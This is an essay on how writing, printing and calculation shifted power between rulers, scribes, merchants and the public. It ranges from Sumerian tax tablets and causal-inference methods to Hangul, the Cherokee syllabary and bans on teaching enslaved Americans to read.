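# How writing, printing, calculation and computing shifted power between groups, and what that suggests about AI

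## Four cognitive tools and how to tell who gained from them

Writing, printing, calculation and computing are cognitive tools, meaning techniques or machines that extend what people can remember, copy, calculate or decide. A tax collector with a written list can keep track of more debts than anyone could remember, and a printer can print several hundred copies of a pamphlet in the time a scribe takes to finish a handful. On the whole, these tools have made societies richer and better informed. They have also shifted power between groups, and historians and economists disagree about which groups gained and why. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), which can do some of the clerical and analytical work that rulers and employers have always needed other people to do.

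The groups are rulers and their officials, clergy, merchants, the owners of workshops and machines, skilled workers such as scribes and bookkeepers, and the wider public. The boundaries between them have changed over time. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis wrote in *The Bias of Communication* (1949) that in the early city states of Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, the chief priest of the temple was also the god's direct representative in government. In early modern Europe, by contrast, princes and the Church often competed for the same revenue.

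### A short timeline

| Date | Tool | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| about 3300 BCE | Writing on clay in Mesopotamia | Officials could keep accounts that outlasted anyone's memory |
| 1202 | Leonardo of Pisa's manual *Liber Abaci* | European merchants began to learn written arithmetic with the digits 0 to 9 |
| about 1450 | Johannes Gutenberg's press in Mainz | One setting of metal type yielded hundreds of copies |
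| 1642 | Blaise Pascal's adding machine | Gears carried the tens |
| 1850s | Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer | Offices could buy a calculating machine |
| 1945 | ENIAC, an American electronic computer | A machine performed thousands of additions a second |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Getty's *Where Did Writing Come From* puts the earliest known writing at around 3400 BCE. EBSCO's *Sumerians Invent Writing* gives dates between 3300 and 3100 BCE and explains that the dates vary because writing developed gradually and scholars find it hard to say where proto-writing ends. German archaeologists excavated about 5,000 of the earliest tablets from the Sumerian city of Uruk between 1928 and 1976, according to *Cuneiform Writing in Mesopotamia Begins at Uruk*. One tablet from the period probably lists the names of slaves, with a drawn hand representing their owner.

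Chinese printers worked from carved wooden blocks centuries before Gutenberg and had movable type by about 1040. Calculation has no single starting point. Innis connected early Mesopotamian mathematics with the running of temple property and trade, and the Babylonian habit of counting in sixties survives in the sixty-minute hour. The method changed in medieval Europe. With ten digits and place value, a merchant could work a sum on paper and leave the steps for someone else to check, which a counting board does not allow.

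### Better off, and still less powerful

Power is control over revenue, force and decisions that other people must obey. Someone can have one of these without the others, as a banker may have a large income and no troops. Written records affect all three. They increase legibility, which is how easily a ruler can see and count people, land and output. Greater legibility in turn increases state capacity, a government's ability to tax, administer, build and enforce. A king who does not know which villages grew barley this year can only guess what to demand from them, however many soldiers he has.

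A group can gain from a tool and still lose power. Suppose the peasants of a valley harvest 100 sacks of grain, of which the prince takes 20. Cheap printed farming manuals raise the harvest to 120 sacks, but printed tax forms help the prince collect more, and he now takes 36. The peasants keep 84 sacks instead of 80, so they eat better. But 16 of the 20 extra sacks have gone to the prince, his share of the harvest has risen from 20 to 30 per cent, and he can feed more guards. The prince has captured the gain, which means he has received the larger share of the wealth or power that a tool creates.

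Innis's account of Egypt is also two-sided. After about 2000 BCE, he wrote, the masses gained religious and political rights, including a claim to immortality. In the same passage he borrowed a phrase from the archaeologist Gordon Childe, who saw heaven and hell as an instrument for "the domination over men's unruly wills". In *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge*, the media scholar Edward Comor (2017) finds a similar ambiguity in Innis's writing on the modern mass press, which seemed to give power to voters and readers but also gave advertisers and politicians a way to manage them.

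### Three questions to ask of any tool

Who gains from a cognitive tool depends largely on who can use it, who owns or controls its supply, and whether those in power still need the people who use it.

Sometimes a gatekeeper, a person or body that decides who may learn, own or use a tool, limits the number of users. Difficulty can have the same effect. The British anthropologist Jack Goody (1986) pointed out in *Ruptures and continuities* that early forms of writing took so long to learn that they led to a class of literate specialists whom food producers had to support.

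Even a widely shared skill is of limited use if somebody else controls the materials. Egypt supplied the ancient Mediterranean with papyrus. Innis recounts that when an export ban cut off the kings of Pergamum, who were building a library to rival Alexandria's, they turned to parchment on a large scale. The usual weakness of such control is that a ban gives customers a reason to look for a substitute.

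People who use a tool have bargaining power when rulers or employers need them. A king who cannot collect taxes without scribes has to pay them and sometimes listen to them. A new tool may strengthen or weaken their bargaining position. It complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does their work. It can also lead to deskilling, where employers divide or mechanise a task so that less trained, lower-paid people can do it. Rulers may also need the general population less for reasons unrelated to the tool, especially if they have external revenue, meaning income from mines, war booty, trade routes or royal estates that they can collect without most people's cooperation.

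### Innis, Goody and Eisenstein

Innis's theory is the broadest of the general theories about these tools. He argued that heavy, durable media such as stone and clay suit institutions that have to last, especially priesthoods, while light media such as papyrus and paper suit administration over long distances. A group that controls the dominant medium gains what Innis called a monopoly of knowledge, protected by a difficult script or a scarce material. The monopoly makes the society rigid, and eventually people at its margins break the monopoly by adopting a different medium.

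He illustrates his argument with a sequence from European history. Monasteries dominated learning while books were written on parchment. Copyists had to transfer the old papyrus texts to parchment one at a time, so choosing what to copy amounted to censorship, and pagan authors fared badly. Paper, which came to Europe through the Islamic world, favoured cities, universities and lawyers. Guilds of copyists then controlled the trade in the large towns until printing started in Germany, at the edge of their influence.

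The pattern is suggestive, but Innis did not test it. He chose his cases knowing how they ended. Some of his links rest on little more than timing: the decline of Egyptian royal authority was, in his words, "probably coincident" with a priestly discovery about the calendar. A theory that predicts both monopoly and its eventual collapse is also hard to refute unless it predicts when the collapse will happen. Some of his own details suggest causes other than the medium, such as the taxes set by Parliament that protected the monopoly of *The Times* in nineteenth-century London. Comor defends Innis against the charge of determinism on the ground that he wrote of tendencies, never of necessities. A narrower, falsifiable version would predict that a group gains from controlling a medium that is costly or hard to learn, and loses power when a cheaper rival medium appears.

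Goody asked a smaller question about what writing does for government. In *The state, the bureau and the file* (1986) he compared the first literate states of the ancient Near East with the largely oral states of Africa. Large African kingdoms had specialised political institutions without depending on writing, so writing cannot be a precondition of organised rule. But it does change how officials work. In a passage included in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who counted the use of written documents among the marks of bureaucracy. Goody adds that some of the other marks follow from this one. Impersonal recruitment, for instance, often means a written examination, which tests applicants on the letters, memos and files they will later handle. In earlier administrations, officials did business face to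 face. If Goody is right, the first gains from writing should go to governments and the people who staff them.

The central figure on printing is the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, an abridgement of her 1979 work, Eisenstein (2005) argues that the press changed how learned communities collected, stored and retrieved information, and how they kept in touch with one another. She gives special weight to what she calls the preservative powers of print. She describes printing as "an agent, not the agent, let alone the only agent, of change". She says the book deals mainly with Latin-reading professional elites in Western Europe and leaves political movements for another volume. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know who gained power, because a revolution in scholarship could in principle leave the power of princes and bishops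 unchanged.

The standing objection to all such theories is that technology does not act by itself, and the historian Adrian Johns raised it against Eisenstein. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes his view that "it is not printing per se that possesses preservative power", only printing that people put to particular uses. Johns's example was the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who struggled to control his own printed work. Peter Stallybrass concedes that Eisenstein's thesis has problems but thinks the case for printing's revolutionary effects is stronger than she made it.

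Johns's point seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to every tool. A ledger, for example, raises no tax unless an official backed by soldiers uses it. But the tool may still matter. Tools alone don't determine who gains, since printing helped different groups in different places. In China, by Innis's account, Buddhists were the first to print from blocks on a large scale, and the reproduction of the classics, with the state's support, then strengthened Confucianism. In Germany, printers produced pamphlets against the established Church. We also can't safely assume that a new tool will leave the ranking of groups unchanged, as it should if institutions alone determined who gained. The most informative cases are places that received the same tool under different rules.

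### Telling cause from coincidence

Powerful people tend to get new tools early. Comor, summarising Innis, writes that media become ubiquitous "because they are handy to vested interests". Early access makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose a rich trading city acquires a press in 1480 and is richer still in 1550. The press may have enriched the city, the city's wealth may have attracted the printer, or a new trade route may have brought both the press and the extra wealth. The surviving record is also biased, as Innis himself pointed out. Clay and stone outlast papyrus, so historians know most about the institutions that wrote on them.

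One way round the problem is to use an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects whether a place adopted the tool but has no other connection with the outcome. For printing, economists have used distance from Mainz, because the craft spread outwards with people who had learned it there. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of the cities near Mainz and 20 per cent of the distant ones have a press by 1500, and that the near cities grow by 8 percentage points more over the next century. If distance affects growth only through presses, the 40-point difference in adoption caused the 8-point difference in growth, so having a press raised a city's growth by 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 points. The estimate depends on that assumption. Mainz lies on the Rhine, and if being near the river was good for trade anyway, the 20 points include growth that the river caused.

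Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places that got something with the change in places that did not. In a hypothetical example, a king introduces a written land register in one district, and tax revenue there rises from 10 to 16 coins per household. In the next district, which has no register, it rises from 8 to 11. The register's estimated effect is 3 coins rather than 6, since revenue would apparently have risen by 3 without it. The method assumes that revenue in the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether it did so in earlier years, but that check will not reveal the problem if the king chose the first district because he expected a boom there.

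It is much easier to tell what caused a shift in power when no ruler chose the change being studied. The voyages after 1492 carried crops between the Old World and the New and changed what farmers in most countries could profitably grow. Mayshar et al. (2019) argue that taxable cereals, rather than abundant food as such, led to hierarchies and states. SciTechDaily describes how the researchers used this exchange of crops as a natural experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

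For the earliest states there are no district accounts to compare, so researchers compare whole societies, some of which are related. If ten neighbouring peoples all have kings and writing, they may have inherited both from a single ancestor, in which case they amount to one piece of evidence, not ten. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing societies along a language family tree. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a tree of the world's languages, with data on writing for a smaller subset. A statistical model estimates how often societies moved, along the branches, between having neither writing nor a state, having one of them, and having both. If societies that already had states took up writing much more often than societies without, statehood probably encouraged writing. Opie and Atkinson found evidence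 that each encouraged the other. They repeated the estimate over 1,000 versions of the tree because the deeper branches are uncertain.

Societies also borrow traits from societies they are not related to, as when a people takes its alphabet from a trading partner who speaks an unrelated language. Opie and Atkinson reran their analyses on the assumption that the traits had appeared late within the ten largest language families. Most of the results held, though in one version the evidence linking grain to taxation became weak. They accept that the model does not explicitly include borrowing or the environment, and that any causal reading depends on its assumptions. *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution of complex societies* rejects their causal conclusions outright. A tree of this kind yields a probable order of events, but the same order could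 arise if something else, such as war, led societies to adopt kings first and scribes soon after. The method is still an improvement on older counts that treated related societies as independent cases.

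## Written records and the power to tax

If Goody was right that governments were the first to gain from writing, the gain should be easiest to find in taxation. Soldiers can empty a granary once without records, but taking a similar amount every year without ruining the farmers or driving them away requires knowing what each village has already paid and whether the collectors are honest.

### From a barley field to a tax account

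Taxation also requires a suitable crop. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the American political scientist James C. Scott asked why there have been wheat, rice and maize states but no lentil or potato states, and argued that cereals are easier to tax. They grow above ground, where an official can see them, and a whole field ripens at about the same time. The grain stores well and is easy to transport in bulk and measure exactly. Farmers can leave potatoes or cassava in the ground for a year or more after they ripen, and a collector who wants them has to dig them up one by one. Lentils and chickpeas dry and store well, but they ripen over an extended period, so much of the crop is still unripe if the collector comes early and has been eaten, hidden or sold if he comes late.

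*Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) makes the same point in terms of the effort of collecting tax. Officials must visit several times a year when neighbouring areas grow crops that mature at different times, but one visit secures most of the year's output when everything ripens together. A crop that ripens all at once is also easier to enter in a register.

Suppose an official visits a village before the harvest, grades its fields by soil and expects 500 sacks of barley. The tax is a fifth, which Scott thinks is about the least an early state would have taken, so the village owes 100 sacks. It delivers 70. A year later a different official arrives, and the headman swears that the village paid in full. If nobody kept a register, the official has only the headman's word. A tablet showing 30 sacks outstanding would let him ask for them on top of the new year's tax.

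The ruler can also use records to check on his own staff. If the village's receipt shows 70 sacks and the granary's account shows 62, eight sacks have disappeared on the road, and the ruler knows which carrier to question. This works only if different people keep the two accounts, since a clerk who writes both can make them agree. Scott warns that officials have always forged records for private advantage or to please their superiors. In the working paper *Writing and the State*, the economic historians Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan cite evidence that controlling local governors remained "a huge problem" in the ancient Near East, because the governors knew more about their districts than the palace did.

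Surviving tablets document most of these steps. Those from the Sumerian city of Umma, many from the later third millennium BCE, describe landholdings by size, soil quality and expected yield, which assessors used to set the tax. Umma's officials also wanted a census by location, age and sex so they could assign labour duties and conscript soldiers. According to Scott, they never completed it, except perhaps for people who depended directly on the temples. Clerks elsewhere in Sumer kept something like a running balance of work owed and work done.

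### Tokens, clay balls and tablets

Accounting in Mesopotamia is much older than writing. Officials first used small clay tokens to stand for quantities of goods. Shortly before 3300 BCE, they began to enclose sets of tokens in hollow clay balls and roll a carved cylinder seal over the damp surface. Nobody could then remove a token or check the contents without breaking the ball. On some balls, officials also pressed the tokens into the outside, which left marks that anyone could count.

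With the number on the outside, the tokens inside were redundant, so officials flattened the clay into tablets that carried number marks and seal impressions, sometimes with a sign for the commodity. By about 3300 BCE, clerks at Uruk had developed a much larger set of signs. Benati and colleagues explain that while a numerical tablet recorded a quantity of one thing, the new tablets could list people as well as goods and combine several transactions in one document.

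The script may not have developed from tokens alone. Artnet News' *Do These Ancient Seals Unlock Clues to the Origins of Writing?* describes a study that traces some of the signs to pictures on cylinder seals, including vessels and fringed cloth carried in nets. The study has critics, but even if it is right, the script still had an administrative origin, because the seals were also used in moving and storing goods.

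Scholars disagree about whether the Uruk tablets are writing. Maiocchi (2025), in *A Critical Examination of the Current Paradigms on the Origin of Writing*, uses "writing" only for systems that record speech. He calls the earliest Uruk tablets proto-writing because they contain very few phonetic spellings, if any. Benati and colleagues call the same tablets true writing and use "proto-writing" for the earlier numerical tablets. The distinction hardly matters for taxation, because a record of how much barley someone owes does not need grammatical sentences.

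The 1,790 tablets in the earliest group from Uruk are all administrative records or lists of words, with the possible exception of one disputed list. According to Scott, Mesopotamian clerks used the script for bookkeeping for more than 500 years before anyone used it for myths, hymns or chronicles.

Writing may not have begun as bookkeeping everywhere, and it may not have begun at Uruk. The best-dated tablets there are seven from the floor of one building, and Maiocchi puts them at around 3250 BCE. Excavators at Abydos in Egypt found 186 small inscribed tags of bone and ivory in a royal tomb that may be as old. In Iran, clerks used a separate script, proto-Elamite, almost entirely for administration. Desset, in *Considerations on the history of writing in Iran*, argues that it arose at the same time as the Uruk script, and that current dating methods can hardly separate the two. Maiocchi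 suspects that specialists favour the region they study. Early Egyptian signs had more to do with royal display, and Maya and Aztec rulers used writing to advertise their achievements and family connections. Bookkeeping therefore explains the beginnings of writing in Mesopotamia and Iran better than it explains writing in general.

### Taxing societies and writing societies

Opie and Atkinson's language-tree study tests the link between records and taxes across a wider range of cases. Of its 868 cultures, fewer than 200 have data on writing and only 83 have data on taxation.

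| Societies | Number with writing | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levied taxes | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Levied no taxes | 5 | 53 | 9% |
| States | 21 | 27 | 78% |
| Non-states | 16 | 147 | 11% |

Opie and Atkinson measured the strength of each link with a log Bayes factor, which is higher the better the data fit a model in which two traits influence each other's gain and loss, compared with a model in which the traits change separately. By convention, a value above 10 counts as very strong evidence. The value was 19.90 for taxes and writing and 48.40 for states and writing. When they reran the analysis with late-appearing traits, the value for taxes and writing fell to 9.15, which is still strong evidence.

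In the fitted model, writing and states also made each other much more likely. Societies with writing became states at a rate of 0.17, against 0.02 for societies without it. States adopted writing at a rate of 0.15, against 0.01 for non-states, and did not lose it afterward. Maiocchi (2019), in *Writing in Early Mesopotamia*, had already described the relation between writing and society at Uruk as reciprocal feedback. Scott's examples of collapse also fit this pattern. When the Greek palace states fell around 1200 BCE, their script disappeared with them, and Greeks later borrowed a new one from the Phoenicians.

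The result on taxes is less certain. The model puts the rate at which untaxed societies adopt writing at zero. Taken literally, this means that the five untaxed societies with writing must once have levied taxes, adopted writing and then stopped taxing. It seems likelier that some of them borrowed a script from a neighbour. The table also shows that 18 of the 30 taxing societies had no writing, so writing helps tax collectors but is not essential. Benati and colleagues point out that most of the societies in the smaller sample entered the record between 1800 and 1950 CE, some 5,000 years after the first tablets. These societies are good evidence that taxes, states and writing tend to go together, but they reveal little about what happened at Uruk.

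The evidence for Scott's rule that grain makes states is also mixed, and the link evidently varies by region. Grain was the main crop in 76 of 90 states. Half of the grain-growing societies with tax data levied taxes (19 of 38), compared with 10 of 44 others, though the log Bayes factor for grain and taxes was only 3.38. Most of the 14 states without grain were small ones in tropical Africa that lived on roots and tubers. When Opie and Atkinson looked only at the Atlantic–Congo language family, which covers much of that region, the link between grain and statehood disappeared.

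### Larger buildings and the same weapons

The best quantitative evidence for the period of the first tablets comes from Benati and colleagues, who collected archaeological data on 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran at 50-year intervals between 3500 and 2900 BCE. To find out what changed after a place adopted writing, they compared each site with itself over time, controlling for temperature, rainfall and changes common to all sites in a period.

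No tax receipts survive that would allow a direct comparison, so the analysis uses physical traces as proxies. Large buildings with remains of administrative work are a proxy for the ability to raise labour and revenue. Seals showing scenes of authority or organised work, and images of a bearded "priest-king", are a proxy for a bureaucracy with several layers. Fortifications and metal weapons are a proxy for the capacity to coerce.

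Polities that adopted writing built more and larger government buildings and were more likely to show signs of a layered bureaucracy. The result held when Benati and colleagues measured the outcomes 50 years after adoption. They found no increase in fortifications or weapons, which were associated instead with the earlier numerical tablets. This sequence makes sense if rulers already had armed men when writing arrived and used records to turn occasional seizures into regular income. But the presence of a wall or a dagger is a crude measure of military strength, and a ruler with better accounts could have fed twice as many guards without changing it.

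Uruk was by far the largest settlement when writing appeared there, which suggests that size mattered for the invention. Writing then spread to polities under religious elites, while those under more secular, clan-based leaders kept using seals and tokens. Neither a polity's size nor its distance from Uruk predicted whether it adopted writing.

Benati and colleagues explain this by how each kind of elite got people to meet their obligations. Clan leaders in the north could rely on kinship and personal ties. Southern temples organised large numbers of unrelated people, so their officials needed another way to track what each worker owed. Scott quotes a more political suggestion, that peoples on the edge of Mesopotamia refused writing because they associated it with oppression. The temple explanation fits the northern evidence better, because northern settlements had an administration that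 sealed storerooms and controlled stored goods, but no script.

The finding about religious elites also weakens the finding about state capacity. When Benati and colleagues control for religious rule, the effect of writing disappears for most of their measures and remains only for the seals. They think that religious elites adopted writing and that writing then strengthened their states. It is equally possible that temple elites would have built on a grand scale without it. One of the measures is the image of a priest-king, which we would expect to find where priests rule, with or without writing. The two explanations are hard to separate with 32 sites, and I would put more weight on the administrative result than on the result for buildings.

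### Slaves and trades in the tablets

We cannot tell from the strength of an administration who paid for it. *The dawn of inequality* (Bertazzini, Eckhoff and Heldring, 2026) studies southern Iraq between 3900 and 1900 BCE, divided into 1,094 squares of five kilometres by five. Between 2900 and 2600 BCE, the share of this area under a state rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare the squares that joined a state with those whose status did not change.

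Bertazzini and colleagues draw their evidence on inequality from about 100,000 clay tablets. They searched the texts for Sumerian and Akkadian words for slaves and for 33 professions, which they grouped into 13 sectors such as farming, textiles and metalworking. After state formation, the share of sectors mentioned in the nearest city rose by 12 percentage points more than in the comparison areas, and the chance that its tablets mentioned a slave rose by 25 points more. Both effects are about twice the average for the whole sample. Mentions of merchants and of property also rose by 14 points each. The researchers conclude that early states protected trade and property, that some people gained much more than others from the resulting growth, and that these differences later developed into slavery.

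This evidence is difficult to interpret because the same institutions produced it. Temples recorded the potters to whom they issued barley, but potters who worked for their neighbours went unrecorded. A city without clerks scores zero for slavery, however many slaves it had. The study's period starts about 600 years before writing, so every place automatically scores zero for those years. The absence of different trends before 2900 BCE is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Scott reports that the oldest Uruk tablets already deal with war captives and with male and female slaves. If so, slavery existed well before the territorial states that appear to have spread it. A search for Sumerian and Akkadian words may miss some of this early evidence, because scholars still dispute which language, if any, the first tablets record.

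Bertazzini and colleagues partly address this problem by controlling for the number of surviving tablets. The effects barely shrink, to 10 points for sectors and 24 for slavery. City walls, which archaeologists can find without written records, became 23 points more common in the new states. These results make it less likely that better record-keeping explains the whole pattern, although walls are evidence of defence and only weak evidence of who was rich.

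Graves are better evidence of inequality. Burials from before about 3100 BCE show little difference in wealth. In the Royal Cemetery of Ur, from roughly 2600 to 2340 BCE, a few people were buried with gold objects and sacrificed attendants, while many graves of the period contained no goods. Inequality therefore grew, but it is uncertain how much of the growth came through taxation, because Bertazzini and colleagues have no good measure of household wealth and did not study fiscal policy.

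### Domination with and without writing

The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss wrote that writing "seems to favor rather the exploitation than the enlightenment of mankind", in a passage that Scott quotes at the front of his book. He added that the centralised, stratified state appears to need writing to reproduce itself. Some early accounting records support his view. According to Benati and colleagues, clerks classified dependent workers by sex and age, using the same accounting practices as for domestic animals.

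However, this goes too far as a claim about what states need. The Inka governed a large Andean empire without a script, and their officials recorded numbers on knotted cords called quipu. Scott allows for this case, since he holds that even the earliest states needed a systematic way to record numbers, but that knots would do. This makes his claim less informative, because almost any large government will turn out to have some method of counting. The Asante kingdom in West Africa, which Benati and colleagues also list among large states without writing, is stronger evidence against Lévi-Strauss's claim than the Inka are, as are the six states without writing in Opie and Atkinson's sample.

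Hierarchy can also exist without a state. *The Origins of States*, a blog post about research by Schönholzer and François, reports that a fifth of the pre-state societies in their data were hierarchical. Intensive record-keeping did not make rulers secure, either. The Third Dynasty of Ur and the Qin dynasty in China kept some of the most thorough records of any regime Scott describes, but the first lasted about a century and the second 15 years. Scott notes that many peasant revolts began with the burning of the local records office, which suggests that rebels understood what the records were for.

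Writing may also have helped rulers do without their subjects' consent. The political scientist David Stasavage, in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), argues that many early rulers governed with councils because they did not know what people produced. Council members did know, and could bargain with that information. *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020) likewise argues that councils were more likely where rulers lacked the information to extract revenue, and tests this using local variation in how well land suited farming. Rulers could instead use a bureaucracy. Officials they chose and controlled could measure the fields, and writing let those officials communicate over distance and time.

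Benati and colleagues report Stasavage's finding that societies with writing were just as likely to have council government as societies without it. On the reasoning above, they should have been less likely to have it, so the finding is awkward for Lévi-Strauss and, at first sight, for Stasavage too. One possible explanation is that writing helps whoever already governs. A king can use his officials' written reports to replace a council's knowledge, and a council can use written records to hold a king to what he agreed. Another possible explanation is that the sample includes many societies that, by the nineteenth century, had borrowed a script for religion or trade but had never used it to measure fields.

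Councils also did not always protect ordinary taxpayers. Some of Stasavage's early councils involved much of the community, but others were small gatherings of the elite, who may have welcomed an accurate count of the peasants' barley. Rulers sometimes intervened on behalf of ordinary people. Urukagina, who ruled the Sumerian city of Lagash in the third millennium BCE, tried to curb extortion by officials, including their charges for funerals, and later Mesopotamian kings often cancelled debts by edict. But a farmer who thought a clerk had entered 60 sacks instead of 70 could not check the tablet himself, because few people outside the temples and palaces could read one until merchants and others began to keep their own archives after about 2000 BCE.

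## Who was allowed to learn to read and write

A clerk who writes tax tablets is more secure in his position when few other people can read them. Long training keeps the number of readers low, because most families cannot spare a son from the fields for several years. A palace or temple that runs the schools can also choose which sons to admit. If it reserves its offices for the men it has trained, nobody else can compete for those well-paid posts.

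Scarcity helps scribes bargain only if they have more than one possible employer. If a province has only the ten scribes it needs and several estates want to hire them, they can ask for more grain. If the palace is the only employer, a scribe who quarrels with it has nowhere else to use his skill. Mesopotamian scribes seem to have started in this weaker position. Benati and colleagues note that they trained for years, probably at the palace's expense, and that the palace employed them. Their power over farmers depended on keeping the palace's favour.

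Some officials may have kept records partly to demonstrate the power of people who could write over people who could not. LibreTexts' *Who Wrote the Text in Question and Why?* suggests this motive for a few tablets from Godin Tepe, an outpost in western Iran, that list so few animals and so little dairy produce that officials hardly needed to write them down. The officials may instead have had to account for small quantities to their superiors.

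### Scribes, tomb builders and merchants

Egyptian scribal schools trained the people who supervised administration, building work and temples. *Scribal Education* reports that in most periods the schools admitted only boys from elite families. The exception was the Middle Kingdom, from about 1980 to 1630 BCE, when scribes were scarce and men from humbler families had a chance to rise. The schools apparently relaxed this restriction when the state needed more clerks than elite families could supply.

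The usual estimate that about 1 per cent of Egyptians were literate probably counts only the fully trained. Literacy was much more common in Deir el-Medina, the village of the craftsmen who cut and painted the royal tombs. Scientific American reports that most men there could read and write in some periods, and that the villagers left love poems, private letters and records of legal disputes. Yet they went on building the king's tombs, and their literacy did not change who governed Egypt.

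Mesopotamian merchants used writing extensively. The first large group of private archives in cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Mesopotamia, comes from Kanesh in central Anatolia, where traders from the Assyrian city of Ashur had settled by the nineteenth century BCE. Michel (2018), in *Constitution, Contents, Filing and Use of Private Archives*, reports that 22,500 tablets were found at the site, nearly all of them in the merchants' quarter. Letters often make up 40 to 45 per cent of an archive. Families with members in both cities relied on them to exchange news and instructions, although a letter from Ashur took about six weeks to arrive by donkey caravan.

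The archives also gave traders a record they could check, which the barley farmer lacked. A merchant sealed a loan contract inside a clay envelope, and the parties and witnesses rolled their seals over the outside. When the debtor repaid, one way to cancel the contract was to break the envelope, which the merchants called "killing" the tablet.

The merchants could do all this with fewer than 70 of the several hundred signs in full cuneiform. Significant numbers of women in Assyria and Babylonia could also read and write in this period, and one of them complained that her relatives had not sent even "a tablet two fingers long". The Assyriologist Niek Veldhuis, whose work LibreTexts summarises, calls this functional literacy. He contrasts it with the technical literacy of diviners and mathematicians and with the scholarly literacy of the best scribes. Those scribes took pride in "emphasizing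 and even increasing complexity", which is partly why the script was hard.

It is uncertain how far the skill spread. *Orality, Literacy, and the Psychology of Babylonian-Assyrian Orthography* accepts the case for wider literacy but notes that even people who could read did so far less intensively than we do. Much of the evidence comes from a single district, where a fire happened to bake the clay tablets. Excavators have found only 24 tablets from this period in Ashur itself.

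An oligarchy of merchants dominated Ashur, a city that had been important in long-distance trade since the third millennium BCE. Their wealth probably came before their archives, so writing may not explain their dominance. It did let them run a business six weeks' journey away without a palace scribe. The palace could still decide whom it trained, but this mattered less once people with money had a simpler form of writing and a use for it.

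### The alphabet, Hangul and the Cherokee syllabary

If a difficult script keeps the number of readers small, an easier one should spread reading and weaken the people who had mastered the old script. The alphabet is the obvious candidate because it needs only 20 or 30 signs. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes a strong claim about the alphabet's effects by the psychologist David Olson, who thought that the alphabet and the printing press helped to explain distinctive ways of thinking in Western societies.

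The Egyptian evidence counts against giving the alphabet so much credit. Egyptian scribes had about two dozen signs for single consonants and could have written with those alone, but they kept the hundreds of others. Literacy may still have risen from about 1 per cent in the third millennium BCE to about 7 per cent by the fourth century BCE. Phoenician cities under kings and Athens under its popular assembly used closely related alphabets, so alphabetic writing was compatible with very different governments. Baines (1983), in *Literacy and ancient Egyptian society*, concludes that writing cannot explain why radical change failed in Egypt or succeeded in Greece, and that societies realise writing's potential in stages over millennia.

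Korea is a better test, because a king deliberately introduced an easy script and his officials wrote down their objections. In 1443 King Sejong presented an alphabet of 28 letters, now called Hangul. Ramsey's *The pragmatic and innovative Choe Sejin* argues that Sejong created it without a committee, to open learning to people who had been shut out of it.

Ch'oe Malli, first counsellor in the royal academy, protested in 1444 against giving Korea its own script. Much of his memorial, translated in Asia for Educators' *Excerpts from the Sejong Sillok* (2022), is about China. He argued that Korea shared China's writing and institutions, and that only "barbarians" such as the Mongols and the Japanese had scripts of their own.

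Ch'oe's other main objection was about careers. Korean clerks wrote in *idu*, which used Chinese characters to help write Korean, so even they had to learn some Chinese. If 28 letters were enough for promotion, he asked, why would anyone "go through agony and pain" to study Neo-Confucian philosophy? He predicted that within a few decades hardly anybody would understand Chinese characters. Ch'oe may have sincerely believed that officials who had not read the sages would govern badly, but he was also defending the qualification that he and his colleagues held.

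Sejong replied that *idu* had been meant to make writing useful to the people, and that the new letters would do the same. Kim explains in *The Officials Petition Against Hangeul* that the petitioners disputed part of this. They maintained that innocent people were convicted because officials were unfair, and that teaching prisoners to read would not help. They had a point, since a prisoner who finds a mistake in his statement still needs a judge who will correct it.

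The king went ahead and proclaimed the script in 1446. Koreans used it for some purposes, but educated people wrote mostly in Chinese until the beginning of the twentieth century. What Ch'oe feared did not happen, because the court never made knowing the 28 letters enough for a career. The examinations for government office remained in classical Chinese until the state abolished them in 1894.

The Cherokee, in what is now the south-eastern United States, had no examinations of this kind and no established class of scribes in their own language. In 1821 a Cherokee named Sequoyah completed a syllabary, a script with one sign for each syllable. A Cherokee speaker who had memorised its 86 signs could read at once, without learning to combine letters. The American politician and linguist Albert Gallatin wrote in 1836 that a Cherokee boy learned in a few weeks what took English-speaking children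 two years (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). Cyca reports that as many as 90 per cent of the Cherokee were literate by the 1830s, which is best read as an upper limit.

The Cherokee had a written constitution by 1827 and a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, from 1828. *Creating Cherokee Print* (Thomas, 2007) argues that scholars have overlooked the missionary Samuel Worcester, who arranged the syllabary, set the type and established the press. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Sequoyah* describes a rival history, offered without written evidence, in which missionaries tried to suppress the script and then made up the story of its miraculous creation.

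An easier script was evidently enough to spread literacy among the Cherokee, and reading helped them organise and argue their case, but the government had the troops to ignore it. According to the National Park Service's *All the People were Amazed*, the syllabary strengthened their efforts to hold on to land that treaties guaranteed. Even so, 7,000 soldiers moved in to force them out in May 1838.

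### Bans on teaching and tests for voters

Georgia, whose militia took part in the removal, had banned teaching enslaved people to read or write in 1829. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 had already set a fine for teaching an enslaved person to write or employing one as a scribe. North Carolina's act of 1830 covered reading as well, and the legislature wrote in its preamble that such teaching tended "to excite dissatisfaction" and produce rebellion. The act still allowed enslaved people to be taught to use figures, a skill that was useful to owners and, unlike writing, could not help someone forge a travel pass.

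Some people learned to read and write despite the bans, including Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist. The bans' effect is hard to judge, because most enslaved people would have had no school to attend even without them. Census figures for 1870 show about 80 per cent of black Americans as illiterate, compared with about 12 per cent of whites.

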